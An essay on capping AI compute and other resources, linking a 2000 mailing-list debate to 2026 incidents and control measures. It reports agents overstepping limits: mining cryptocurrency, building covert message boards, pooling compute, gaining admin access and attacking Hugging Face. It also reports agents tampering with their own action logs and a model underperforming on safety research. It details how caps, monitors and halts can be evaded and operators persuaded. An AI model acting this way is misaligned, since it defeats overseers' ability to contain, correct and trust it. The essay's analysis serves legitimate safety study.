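Rogers's proposal fits the forecasts much better than it fits the design assumptions. Rogers expected slow growth, and a cap requires somebody to be able to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky defended the harsher assumptions by comparing the stakes. An AI that controls traffic puts a few million lives at risk, while one with nanotechnology could affect billions. Arithmetically, even a 0.1 per cent chance of the second deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. He thought this showed that designers should consider the stakes as well as the odds, though he did not take the arithmetic literally.

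Yudkowsky rejected any solution that relies on the AI's limited intelligence because, although it might work very well in the short term, it would "fail utterly in the long term". This objection to Rogers's plan is weaker than it appears, since Rogers wanted only a temporary cap, but it becomes serious if the safeguards take too long. Yudkowsky's own simple counter also relies on limited intelligence, because it works only until the AI can find it. He called it a makeshift but still recommended it, and by the same standard he could have recommended a cap.

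Assuming that force will fail is a useful habit for people designing an AI's goals, because it keeps them from relying on restraints to solve the hard problems. They can still add restraints, just as an engineer who designs a bridge for heavy trucks can still post a weight limit. Yudkowsky himself warned that designers can always make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible.

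His account of the takeoff threshold supports combining the two methods. If the threshold depends on computing power and on skill at self-rewriting, a cap limits the computing power and a counter monitors the skill. If a tenth of the hardware gives a tenth of the speed, the AI that makes a million improvements an hour would reach the first threshold after 30 minutes instead of three, and the second 36 seconds later. Half an hour might be enough time for a programmer on call to respond.

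### What a counter could measure today

Eurisko improved in separate steps, and a person could read each new heuristic. In a modern training run, each step changes billions of parameters slightly, and none of those changes is a discovery by itself. A long run could pass 50,000 steps without anything unusual happening, so a useful meter has to measure what the training has achieved rather than count steps.

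One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Perplexity is another way to express this loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This is close to controlled ascent, except that the developer stops at a level of ability instead of after a number of improvements.

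Such a meter would detect some of the software gains that a hardware cap misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration appears to come from greater efficiency.

But a meter that recorded only pretraining loss would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. If that measure is Epoch AI's index, on which doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, the difference is equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in compute.

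In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much progress a perplexity limit would leave out. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If other models behave in the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit left developers with no way to improve them except at fixed perplexity.

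Developers could also game the metric. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still favour a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of measures.

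In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports that two of his concerns are that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. An AI in a controlled ascent could similarly keep working out improvements during the pause and only delay applying them.

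Broader tests of capability capture the gains from reinforcement learning, but they are slow and imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration on its index to April 2024. METR's measure of the length of task an AI can complete shows a 40 per cent acceleration, dated to October 2024. These dates are six months apart, while a hard takeoff would be over in weeks. Epoch scores Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which is equivalent to roughly a threefold difference in training compute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

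The closest modern equivalent of Eurisko's heuristics is probably the work that AI systems do on their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes giving AI a growing share of the company's development work, though no model can yet design and build its successor alone. Software can count each change that an AI agent makes to the training code or methods, so a developer could limit how many such changes go into use before a person has reviewed them.

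Somebody would still have to define an improvement. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem in deciding which uses of compute should count towards a limit. They would rather include harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI, and they note that the simplest robust definition is to count everything an AI company does. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Ignoring those activities may be reasonable for a compute budget, but it would be a mistake for an improvements counter, because an idea found with little compute can still make a training run much more efficient.

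Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid self-improvement without human oversight, which was also the purpose of controlled ascent. Scientific American reports that Anthropic wants AI laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. Counting unreviewed changes could help show when this is happening, but human reviewers would soon struggle to keep up. If twenty engineers can each review 50 changes a day and the AI agents make 10,000, the agents can work only a tenth of the time. The company could have a second AI review the changes, but the count would then no longer show that a person had checked them.

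## Enforcing the cap on a running system

An operator who sets a cap still has to enforce it while the AI is running. Depending on the resource, that takes a circuit breaker, an operating system quota, a timer, a network filter or a person with the authority to stop the machine. In 2000, people on the Extropians list could only use thought experiments to argue about these methods. Since then, AI agents have got past real limits at companies that meant to contain them, and the companies have described what went wrong.

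### Chips and power

The surest way to limit an AI's chips is to install no more than it may use. If a locked room holds eight H100s and no cable leads to any other computer, no program running there can use a ninth. A circuit breaker on the supply line adds another check. The eight chips draw 5.6 kilowatts, so a breaker sized for them and their supporting equipment would trip if somebody plugged in another eight. The operator has to trust the electricians and everyone who holds a key, but doesn't have to trust any software that the AI could reach.

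Large developers usually run many jobs on one shared cluster. A program called a scheduler assigns machines to jobs, and it might give one AI eight of the cluster's ten thousand chips. That limit is an entry in a database, which anyone with administrator rights can change. Power settings inside the chips have the same weakness if an administrator can adjust them remotely. The operator has to trust the scheduler, everyone who can log in to it, and the security of every system an intruder could use to take over one of their accounts.

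An AI may also react when a resource disappears. OpenAI replayed some internal tasks on which a model had earlier misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. In one replay, the model noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring the same employee's other machines. It also tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI judged the incident low in severity, but an operator who keeps removing chips to offset better software will repeatedly create the same situation.

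Even a perfectly enforced chip limit doesn't control what the AI does with the chips it has. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. During training, the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs, at times that matched when the agent was running code. ROME had used chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case it had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address. No prompt had asked for these actions, and ROME didn't need them to complete its tasks.

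A cap on the number of chips would not have prevented the mining, because ROME used chips the team had already provided. A meter that counted operations might have given the same reading as on an ordinary day of training. The firewall gave the first warning because it monitored a different resource, the traffic leaving the servers. Mining could undermine a cap if ROME used the money to rent chips elsewhere, but the team found no such plan. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

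### Memory, running time and copies

Operators usually enforce the other limits on a running program in software. The operating system blocks memory use beyond a quota or shuts the program down. A timer outside the program ends the run after a set number of hours. The scheduler won't start an eleventh copy if the limit is ten, but it can't prevent someone who has taken the model's weights (its trained parameters) from starting a copy elsewhere. The operator has to trust the operating system, the clock and the scheduler's records. Even when all of them work, each limit applies to only one program or run, and agents can pass work between programs or runs.

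That happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that the agents had improvised inside a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work.

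OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that communication between agents often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system as extra memory. Other agents found the note and realised that they could use the same place to collaborate. In early July the agents' heavy activity took the shared service offline, and engineers rebuilt it. This erased a message board that the people leading the response had not realised existed. The agents had a new one by 8 July. A quota on each sandbox's memory would not have prevented any of this. To cap an AI's memory, an operator has to count every place where the AI can write something and read it later.

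A time limit has a similar gap, because an agent can hand its work to a successor before its time runs out. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the main board was running low on its computing budget and handed its accumulated work to a newer agent with more of its budget left, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. With good enough notes, thirty agents that run for ten hours each, one after another, can do the work of a single agent that runs for twelve and a half days, and a timer on each agent would show nothing unusual.

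Capping only each agent's allowance does not cap the group's total, because agents that run at the same time can pool their allowances. OpenAI reports that agents pooled work and computing power across separate evaluations and achieved far more than any could have alone. If 1,200 agents each have enough compute for one day's work and all join one project, the project gets up to 1,200 days' work in a day.

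Shorter runs might still have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning and rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The attack wound down on 12 July after many runs ended, although Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended together. A limit on effort per task and an acceptable way to give up would have removed part of the agents' reason for looking elsewhere.

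Some agents also tried to change the record of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read it. They succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. A meter therefore has to take its readings from equipment the AI cannot write to. The AI must also be unable to write to the scheduler's database. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an administrator can usually reassign machines.

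The July incident is strong evidence that isolation in software can fail when agents share a service that has undiscovered flaws. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it worked. The incident is weaker evidence about systems with every safeguard switched on, because OpenAI ran the evaluations with reduced safeguards and without its monitors of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that normally surround it in ChatGPT. The agents also did not have to defeat a physical limit, such as a breaker or a missing cable.

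Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. It also reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

### How fast data can leave

Operators can also limit how many bytes leave a building or network each second, either with a slow physical link or with a filter that delays or blocks traffic above a set rate. In May 2025 Anthropic listed such limits among the measures that protect its models' weights, alongside systems that require two people to authorise an action. Crouse (2025) explains in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the purpose was to stop anyone from stealing a complete set of weights. Anthropic reasoned that the weights are so large that even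 a thief who had broken deep into its systems would need a long time to move them out under such a limit. It expected eventually to set the limit low enough that someone would very probably notice the theft before it was complete.

Anthropic aimed these measures at non-state attackers, not its own models, but a narrow channel would slow an AI trying to copy itself out just as much. Anthropic has since revised the policy that included them, publishing version 3.1 in April 2026, so the limits in use now may differ from those of 2025.

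As an illustration, suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

At a gigabyte per second, the same weights could be copied out in 33 minutes. The limit has to apply to the total traffic through all exits, because ten links at 1 megabyte per second each would cut the 23 days to just over two. A thief could also store the weights at a quarter of their original precision, which would probably make the model somewhat worse but would cut the transfer time at 1 megabyte per second to under six days. The operator has to trust the filter and the list of exits, and that list has to include portable drives and employees' laptops.

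Whether 23 days is long enough depends on how soon somebody notices. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, and the security alert that exposed them came on 19 July. At 1 megabyte per second, 950 gigabytes could leave in those eleven days, nearly half the weights in this example. If a monitor raises the alarm within 15 minutes and someone cuts the link at once, less than a gigabyte is lost, or under 0.05 per cent of the weights.

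A limit that protects weights barely restricts text. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens a second, the combined output of 2,500 agents writing 100 tokens a second each. A 500-page book in plain text would leave in about a second. An operator who worries about what the AI might write, as well as about losing the AI itself, needs either a limit thousands of times lower or someone to read the output.

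### Stopping a running AI

A halt order sets the AI's allowance to zero. If the AI runs on a single machine, the operator can unplug it. In a company with thousands of jobs on shared machines, somebody has to find the right job and stop every part of it, including any part that restarts automatically.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent practising search tasks in training found a gap in the network's configuration and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) has a headline saying that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its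 most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and then added blocks in two independent layers.

OpenAI had already tightened its network isolation after the July incident, but the restriction on the agent's internet access still depended on configuration, which can have unnoticed gaps. The episode does not show that a computer with no network connection would leak. Monitoring worked much better than in July, with detection in minutes instead of days, but the halt was slow.

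OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's current rules from training to release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞 describes the barriers around each job: a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. This tests the barriers against attackers about as capable as the AI inside them, but it works only if those models do their best and report what they find. OpenAI relies on isolation at this stage because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm without it.

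OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new halt system that tracks every research job that uses a model. When a job has to stop, the monitoring software sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the job's permission and refuses the request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

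The engine itself refuses the requests, so stopping a program no longer depends on a researcher having written a stop function into it. The engine also refuses requests if Control Room breaks down or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it. Engineers call this failing closed. It removes an obvious target for an AI, which would halt itself by disabling Control Room. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, while the company handles its public products separately.

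An operator who relies on such a system has to trust the engine and the monitors, and be sure that no copy of the model is running elsewhere. Refusing further output would not by itself stop an ordinary program that an agent had already started on another machine, and it cannot recall a message the agent has sent.

How much an AI can do before a halt takes effect depends on how many agents are running. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 agents write 100 tokens a second each:

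1,000 agents × 100 tokens per second × 35 seconds = 3,500,000 tokens

That is roughly 2.6 million words. OpenAI once used a team of 10,000 agents on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. If it halted a team that size, the total at the same speed would be roughly 26 million words.

Noticing a problem and deciding how to respond usually take much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. The table applies the illustrative rate of 1,000 agents to these delays.

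| Delay | Length | Tokens that 1,000 agents write |
|---|---|---|
| A halt order takes effect | 35 seconds | 3.5 million |
| Monitoring detects the September incident | 15 minutes | 90 million |
| Staff receive an alert and review it under the August rules | 60 minutes | 360 million |
| OpenAI stops the job in September | 2.5 hours | 900 million |

Removing the last 35 seconds would therefore make little difference while people take an hour to decide. OpenAI has automated one decision, so a training job now stops if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, but every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Monitoring also needs computing power, which OpenAI estimated in August at about 20 per cent of that used by the model activity it covers. Under a tight cap, the operator would have to take that computing power from the AI's allowance or install extra chips outside it.

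### Persuading the operators

Somebody has the authority to raise each of these limits, and an AI that cannot break a limit might persuade that person to lift it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with little access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom, over what would feel to the prisoner like years.

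Fabulich, replying to Rogers seven years later, relied less on speed. He joked that an AI might hack its way out with a light and a ballpoint pen, but he took persuasion more seriously. The AI's arguments might reach the wider public, who could be easier to manipulate than its keepers. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI permanently locked up while it begged for a little access, monitored access, or "Just a web browser!" On this account, a series of small, reasonable-sounding exceptions would be enough to free the AI without anyone deciding to release it.

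A resource cap partly answers Vinge's argument, because it can remove the AI's speed advantage over its keeper. The table shows how much thinking an AI can do while its keeper pauses for ten seconds, and how much time passes for the keeper while the AI does three years of thinking.

| AI's speed compared with the keeper's | AI's thinking time in a ten-second pause | Keeper's time while the AI thinks for three years |
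|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times | 116 days | 95 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 hours | 26 hours |
| Equal | 10 seconds | 3 years |

At a million times human speed, the AI could spend months on each sentence, and the keepers would have no time to consult anyone. At equal speed, they could take a night to consider a request and discuss it with colleagues. But slowing the AI does not make its arguments worse if it has long enough to prepare them. A cap that lasts ten years gives an AI at human speed ten years to study its keepers, and if the operators run a thousand copies, the copies have ten thousand years of thinking time in total. Fabulich's objection still largely applies, since a plea to the public can be effective at any speed.

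Chatbots can already shift people's stated political opinions in a single conversation. But a person risks very little by changing a stated opinion, whereas a keeper who lifted a cap would be breaking a rule, probably in front of colleagues. However, the kind of confined AI Vinge had in mind would be far more capable than such a chatbot.

Operators can make persuasion harder by ending any conversation in which the AI asks for more resources, by giving the power to change a limit to people who never talk to it, and by requiring two people to approve each change. If an AI has a 10 per cent chance of persuading any one approver, and the two decide independently, it has a 1 per cent chance of persuading both. But over a hundred separate attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 63 per cent, and the decisions will not be independent if the same argument appeals to both approvers.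 Limiting how often anyone may reopen the question would help as much as adding a third approver.

In the incidents at OpenAI and Alibaba, the agents got past their limits without persuading a human guard. During the July attack, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and raised the ethics of doing so with the other agents, who rejected the idea. People failed in more ordinary ways. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in early July did not recognize its significance.

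AI monitors could replace some of the human keepers. They do not get tired or forget to pass on a warning, but other AIs may be able to persuade them too. In July an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

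Operators could rule out persuasion by cutting off all communication, but as Fabulich pointed out, the AI would then be no more use than a "giant space heater". OpenAI faces a milder form of this problem whenever a model finishes training. Before a public release, its employees use the model for real work outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. OpenAI tests the model's alignment beforehand and monitors all its activity, but from then on relies much less on isolation.

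## Using a capped AI and deciding when to lift the cap

Rogers's plan needs an AI that does valuable work while its operators cap its resources. He called a constrained AI extraordinarily useful, but in 2000 he had no way to show it. In 2026 Anthropic published two results in cryptography, the mathematics of protecting data and proving who sent it, and reported how long each took. They give a rough idea of what an AI can do with limited resources.

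### What a small budget buys

HAWK is a method of signing digital documents, designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage charges. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised it on how to organise its work.

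HAWK depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, and Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

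The other result took even less time. ECDSA, a widely used signature standard, relies on mathematical curves generated from "seed" numbers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the agency had chosen them to plant a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known story, in which an NSA employee made the seeds from a joke about getting a pay rise. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning that story, and Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

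This answer makes the curves easier to trust. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and calculated how many possibilities the agency could have chosen from. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, so allowing 16 curves for each starting time gives about 2³⁰ possibilities. The best-known technique for planting a weakness would have needed 2⁷⁰.

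A cap would have delayed both results but might not have prevented them. The table applies if speed falls in proportion to hardware and the model still fits in the remaining memory.

| Hardware left | Tracing the ECDSA seeds | Attacking HAWK |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 30 minutes | 60 hours |
| A tenth | 5 hours | 25 days |
| A hundredth | 2 days | 250 days |
| A thousandth | 3 weeks | Nearly 7 years |

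With a hundredth of the hardware, Mythos would still have found the flaw in about a third of the time HAWK had spent under expert review. That supports Rogers, at least for problems an AI can solve by thinking and running small experiments.

It also weakens the case for the cap as a safeguard. The HAWK attack harmed nobody because HAWK was not yet in use, but an AI could apply the same skills to a scheme that banks rely on. Tracing the seeds was harmless because they were public. If a careless programmer had used the same clock-based generator to make secret keys, an attacker could have tried every starting time in those two years on an ordinary computer. Several models have such skills. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models tested on 191 code-breaking tasks each broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes.

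A cap slows some work less than the table suggests, because people take longer to check the results than the AI takes to produce them. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If the same two people had to check every such result, a model with a quarter of the hardware would still keep them fully occupied. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, since anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

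### Bostrom's stunting problem

A resource cap is one form of "stunting", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014). Stunting also includes restricting an AI's information. A summary by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, lists it as one of four ways to limit what an AI can do, along with boxing it in, giving it incentives to behave, and fitting tripwires. Bostrom thought operators must have their controls in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

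He also saw that the right amount of stunting is hard to find. Too much restriction leaves the operators with mediocre software, while too little may let the AI work out how to improve itself and escape their control. Withholding information may also fail, because a very intelligent system might infer a great deal from a few clues, including the design of its own code.

Rogers's plan depends on there being a cap at which the AI is useful but not dangerous. For code-breaking there may be no such cap, because an AI good enough to find flaws in a proposed cipher is also good enough to find them in one already in use. The benefit depends on who learns of the flaw first and how long they have to respond. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it at the end of July, which gave them weeks of warning that no hardware cap could have replaced.

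An AI's abilities need not all become dangerous at the same time. An operator might want a system that is excellent at proving theorems but poor at designing viruses. A hardware cap is poorly suited to this because it slows every kind of work. Developers can be more selective by leaving subjects out of the training data or blocking certain requests. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses classifiers, programs that judge requests and outputs, to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These methods work less well where useful and harmful skills overlap, as they do in computer security.

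OpenAI has tried to define the upper end of the range. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for release. Stunting would require making the model less capable until it fell below the Critical threshold, which OpenAI did not try to do.

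Companies run useful models on a huge scale and none has caused a catastrophe, so a cap setting that allows useful work without catastrophic harm has evidently existed so far. But an operator can't tell from that record at what level the next model would become dangerous.

Even measuring what a capped system can already do is difficult. When Anthropic's researcher first asked for a better attack on AES, the model barely tried and replied that none was possible. The researcher sent a few short, misspelled messages telling it to look for original ideas, and it eventually found a better attack. An operator who had tested the model before those messages would have badly underestimated what it could do on the same hardware. A cap based on such a test would be too loose from the start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to draw out a model's full abilities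 during testing among the commitments AI companies share.

### Building the safeguards with the capped AI

Rogers wanted the capped AI to help make itself safe to release, mainly by earning or attracting the money for people to leave Earth. He was right that working AI would attract enormous investment, but investors have put much of that money into larger data centres, which increase AI's resources instead of capping them.

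An advantage of Rogers's condition is that anyone can check whether it has been met. Nobody lives permanently and self-sufficiently away from Earth, so under his rule the cap would still be in force 26 years later. At a million departures a year, moving today's eight billion people would take 8,000 years. Distance also might not protect the people who left, because a spacecraft can reach Mars in about seven months and an AI that could build one would soon be able to follow them. Distance would protect them better from an accident confined to Earth.

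In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), Steve Omohundro proposed a more direct use of limited systems, a "scaffolding" strategy. Engineers first build a very limited AI and prove that it is safe. This AI then helps them design a more powerful successor and prove that the successor is safe too. They repeat this until they can do without the restrictions. Omohundro compared the process to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete, so ancient builders supported the stones on a wooden frame and removed it afterwards.

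Part of Omohundro's scaffolding strategy is now practical, since a capped system could write machine-checked proofs about the hardware and software that enforce its cap. The strategy also needs proofs that the system's successor will behave well, and nobody knows how to state that requirement precisely enough to prove it. The strategy may therefore lead to better containment and resource metering long before it leads to a trustworthy AI.

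Samantha Atkins intended her thousands of small steps to bring AI gradually into ordinary work, with each step safe and beneficial to everyone. She wanted people to have their needs met and something worthwhile to do, however many of their tasks machines took over. A laboratory's safety review cannot determine whether people have both.

Small steps let people stop before a mistake becomes serious, but if there are thousands of steps, each will be too small to test. If effective compute rises a millionfold in 5,000 equal steps, each step adds less than 0.3 per cent. The margin of error in Epoch AI's score for a single model is equivalent to about a threefold difference in training compute, and a millionfold rise contains only about 13 threefold steps. Reviewers would have to let many small changes accumulate before they could measure any difference. At one week each, 5,000 reviews would also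 take 96 years.

All these plans take longer under a tighter cap. Suppose the safeguards need 100 years of one researcher's work, and the operators hold the AI's ability constant by removing chips as its software improves. An AI equivalent to 20 researchers would finish in five years, and one equivalent to 200 would finish in six months. The larger system is more dangerous while it runs, but the operators of the smaller one have to avoid mistakes for ten times as long. The safer choice depends on where the danger level lies, which returns to Bostrom's problem.

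The AI might also do poor work on the safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the first two involve undermining safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that developers would eventually catch a model that deliberately held back. He is less confident that they would notice a model that was less motivated by this kind of work, which he thinks already happens to some extent. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a capped AI is worse at safety research than at other work, anyone who judges the plan by the AI's general ability will overestimate it. Operators can guard against poor work by giving the AI problems whose answers they can check, but that excludes many of the hardest alignment questions.

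### Deciding that the danger has passed

In the 2000 discussion, Leitl argued that people could not contain most dangerous technology but could reduce the number of places where a disaster might start "while we're passing the tight spot". He hoped that professionals in the new fields would write rules for themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this did not answer his question, which was what Leitl would consider a win. He asked how people would pass the tight spot if AI, nanotechnology and uploading were all outlawed, and where they would be afterwards.

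Yudkowsky asked about prohibition, but the question is just as hard for a temporary cap. A cap with no stated end may become permanent by default, or it may end when the operators lose patience. Rogers at least named a finishing point, whereas a cap that lasts "until the AI is safe" has none unless somebody specifies what evidence would show that the AI is safe.

The timing of that statement also matters, because a developer with a powerful model waiting has a strong incentive to interpret its own rules generously. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a company's risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He notes that Anthropic's August report narrowed its definition for new biological weapons, so that it now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He accepts that companies sometimes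 have good reasons to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a decision is already pending.

Promises like Rogers's are now common. METR finds that the companies' policies include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are in place. These policies usually base the trigger on what a model can do, whereas Rogers would have based it on hardware.

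OpenAI came close to Rogers's version in August 2026, when it announced that it was tying the pace of development to its safeguards. The announcement followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking skills. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest release-bound models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. This limit on compute was voluntary and temporary, and OpenAI imposed it because the safeguards were not ready. The pause shows that a leading developer can accept such a limit for a short time, but accepting one for years is much harder.

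### Where the conditions stand

One possible condition for lifting the cap is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers use them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A good safety case for today's cap might therefore be weak evidence of what would happen if the operators doubled it.

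日本時事新聞 reports that by November OpenAI required both a model and its safeguards to pass a review before the model moved from research to use by staff, and again before its release to the public. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI adds more tests before a public release, including some from outside organisations for the most capable models. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

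This is a working procedure for loosening restrictions in stages, and in that respect it goes well beyond anything Rogers described. OpenAI runs the procedure itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

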